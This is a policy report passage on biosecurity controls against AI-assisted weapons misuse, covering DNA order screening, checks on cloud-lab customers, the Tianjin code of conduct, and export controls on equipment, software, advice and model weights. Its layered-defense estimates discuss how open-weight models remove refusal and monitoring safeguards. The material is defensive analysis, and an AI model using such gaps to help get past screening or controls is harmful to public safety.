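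The INHR/CNAS recommendations call for screening policies that cover companies that make DNA, their customers, and manufacturers of desktop machines that let laboratories make their own. With a desktop machine, there may be no outside supplier to check each order, so the manufacturer has to build the check into the machine and find out who is buying it.

Researchers reported in 2025 that some screening software had gaps, which its makers then reduced.

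Getting more companies to screen orders may matter more than small improvements in accuracy. Suppose companies with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. If attackers chose suppliers at random, screening would stop 76% of their orders. Raising accuracy to 99% would increase this to about 79%, while extending the original screening to every company would increase it to 95%. Attackers do not choose at random, so the companies that do not screen are an even bigger weakness than in this example.

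DNA screening is especially useful against people who use open-weight models, because it works whichever model gave the advice. Suppose that refusals stop 90% of attempts, monitoring stops half of the rest, and DNA screening stops 80% of what remains:

With a closed model: 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1% get through

With an open-weight model and no safeguards: 0.20, or 20% get through

These figures are invented, and multiplying them probably overstates the protection, because an attacker skilled enough to defeat one safeguard might also defeat others. They still show how much more depends on the laboratory controls once the controls on models are gone.

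There is little direct evidence of how many attacks screening prevents, because few people try to order dangerous DNA and those whom screening deters leave no record. Bengio and colleagues say there is also little direct evidence for most other measures meant to make society more resilient to AI. Screening cannot stop attacks that use chemical weapons, or pathogens stolen from a laboratory or found in nature. Bengio and colleagues list other possible measures, including early detection of outbreaks, stocks of vaccines and medicines, and better ways to stop infections spreading indoors.

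### Customer checks at automated laboratories

A cloud laboratory can apply similar checks to the experiments that customers order remotely. Before opening an account, it can confirm the customer's identity, employer and purpose. It can keep a record of each experiment and have a scientist review any that do not fit the stated purpose.

These checks are more practical for a cloud laboratory than for a chatbot. A laboratory with 500 customers could spend four hours checking each one in a total of 2,000 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users could not spend that long on each user.

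Customer checks still fail if an approved customer lies about the purpose of the work, or if the laboratory sees only one harmless-looking part of a larger project. AI agents could make customers harder to check by placing orders for people the laboratory has never dealt with. A simple precaution is to hold a named person responsible for every order, even if software places it.

The rules for cloud laboratories are less developed than those for DNA suppliers. The INHR/CNAS recommendation on customer checks mentions DNA makers and desktop machines but not cloud laboratories, although another recommendation includes robotics in safety tests. The OPCW's experts have recommended monitoring the development of cloud laboratories, but the organisation has no power to require the laboratories to check their customers.

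### A code of conduct from Tianjin

Some controls depend on scientists themselves. The Tianjin biosecurity guidelines of 2021 set out ten principles for codes of conduct, including research ethics, training and the responsible publication of results. Tianjin University developed them with Johns Hopkins and the InterAcademy Partnership. The guidelines are voluntary, and each university or company can adapt them.

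A code of conduct can help a scientist recognise a risk before publishing a design tool, and make it easier for a junior colleague to question a project. It will not stop someone who wants to cause harm unless a colleague notices and reports them. The INHR/CNAS recommendations describe the guidelines as a useful precedent for AI, because the guidelines try to prevent misuse without hindering beneficial research.

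States have disagreed even over this mild text. When the Biological Weapons Convention's working group met in August 2026, the United States proposed deleting the sentence referring to the guidelines, according to CBW Events. Iran preferred to "take note" of them. China said that an earlier draft had endorsed them and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". An American university had helped to write the guidelines, so the dispute was probably more about giving China credit than about their contents.

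### Export controls on goods, software and advice

Export controls can stop a buyer in another country from getting equipment, materials or knowledge. The Australia Group, which has more than 40 members, coordinates controls related to chemical and biological weapons. The group formed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with ingredients bought through ordinary trade. Its members keep common lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment, and each government decides whether to license an export.

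The members also tell each other when they refuse a sale, and the others should consult the refusing government before approving a similar one. This makes it harder for a refused buyer to get the goods from another member. China and Russia belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the Australia Group, so a buyer can look for biological or chemical equipment in countries that do not follow the common lists.

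Controls work best on goods that few companies make and customs officers can recognise. They may not stop a purchase, but they can make it slower, more expensive and easier for intelligence agencies to notice. AI can help buyers evade the controls, as the case of the Moscow procurement manager shows.

Software is much harder to control than equipment because it does not have to be physically shipped across a border. The Australia Group lists some automated machines for making DNA, and in 2021 it added certain software for them. But its controls on technology exclude information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Without these exceptions, scientists might need a licence to publish an article. The exceptions also mean that a freely published design model is usually not controlled.

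Export controls are even harder to apply to advice. A government can prosecute an engineer who flies abroad to train a weapons team for giving technical assistance, but if someone abroad asks a chatbot for the same help, the developer may not know who or where the user is. Officials also couldn't review millions of conversations to decide whether each answer was an export. Governments can more realistically require developers to block certain help for everyone or to check their customers.

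In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not published weights. The next administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. Such a rule could keep a powerful closed model out of a foreign data centre, but it would not stop anyone from downloading an open one.

#### China's draft list

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New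 Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This distinction makes some sense for preventing misuse, because a company that keeps a model on its own computers can monitor users and block them. However, the export rule alone does not guarantee that the company will do so.

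China's draft export rules would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, less than three weeks after China published the draft. The proposal therefore seems better suited to protecting valuable Chinese technology than to keeping capable models from terrorists, although the final rules could differ.

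### The dispute over peaceful technology

Many developing countries, and China, object that export controls deny them technology for peaceful purposes. They rely on a promise in each of the main weapons treaties:

- Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, as well as promising the exchange of peaceful technology, says that states should avoid hampering each other's development.
- Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes similar promises about chemistry and opposes restrictions on peaceful trade that conflict with the treaty.
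- Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

Critics of export controls argue that a state that has given up these weapons and accepted a treaty's rules should not face extra restrictions from an export-control group it did not join. In 2021 China won a General Assembly vote for a resolution on cooperation in peaceful uses, despite opposition from many Western governments. The objection is especially strong in biology, where the same fermenter can produce either a vaccine or a weapon, and refusing an export can delay public health work.

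Supplier states reply that the treaties also require controls. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from transferring biological weapons to anyone or helping anyone acquire them. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains similar bans. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes the right to peaceful nuclear energy subject to its ban on weapons, and its Article III requires safeguards on nuclear exports. A government could hardly meet these obligations if it approved every sale.

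Suppliers also say that controls make trade possible, because a company is more willing to sell sensitive equipment if its government has checked the buyer. The Australia Group's guidelines say that its measures should not impede normal trade for legitimate purposes. The suppliers' argument is convincing when governments refuse few licences and have good evidence against the buyers they turn down, but weaker when a refusal rests on secret intelligence, because the buyer cannot answer an accusation it has not seen.

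Delegates at the August 2026 session struggled to write both principles into one text. According to CBW Events, some importing countries wanted to be able to challenge a refused licence, and the chair asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for a compromise. India later proposed wording taken largely from earlier review conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Delegates then argued over whether to say "peaceful uses" or "purposes not prohibited under the Convention", and over how much work voluntary reports on the subject would create.

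By the end of the session they had agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers and one of its two sub-paragraphs, but not the other. They reached this agreement by recalling what earlier conferences had said, which left their basic disagreement unresolved.

This disagreement now extends to AI chips and models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Its stated reasons include weapons of mass destruction and the modernisation of China's armed forces. China regards such measures as an attempt to hold back its economy. Both governments can be partly right, because a chip that helps design missiles can also help discover medicines. China could face the same complaint over its own draft list if it refuses to let a developing country install a Chinese model.

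Diplomats have begun to discuss AI safeguards and access together. In February 2026, at UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), speakers from the EU's AI Office, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and elsewhere briefed the Convention's members. They considered how to manage the risks of AI while preserving peaceful biotechnology and supporting Article X.

A supplier could let foreign scientists use a design tool on its own computers instead of sending them a copy. They would get the scientific benefit, and the supplier could watch for misuse. But the supplier could also read their research or cut off their access during a political dispute, so governments that distrust export controls would probably still want their own copy.
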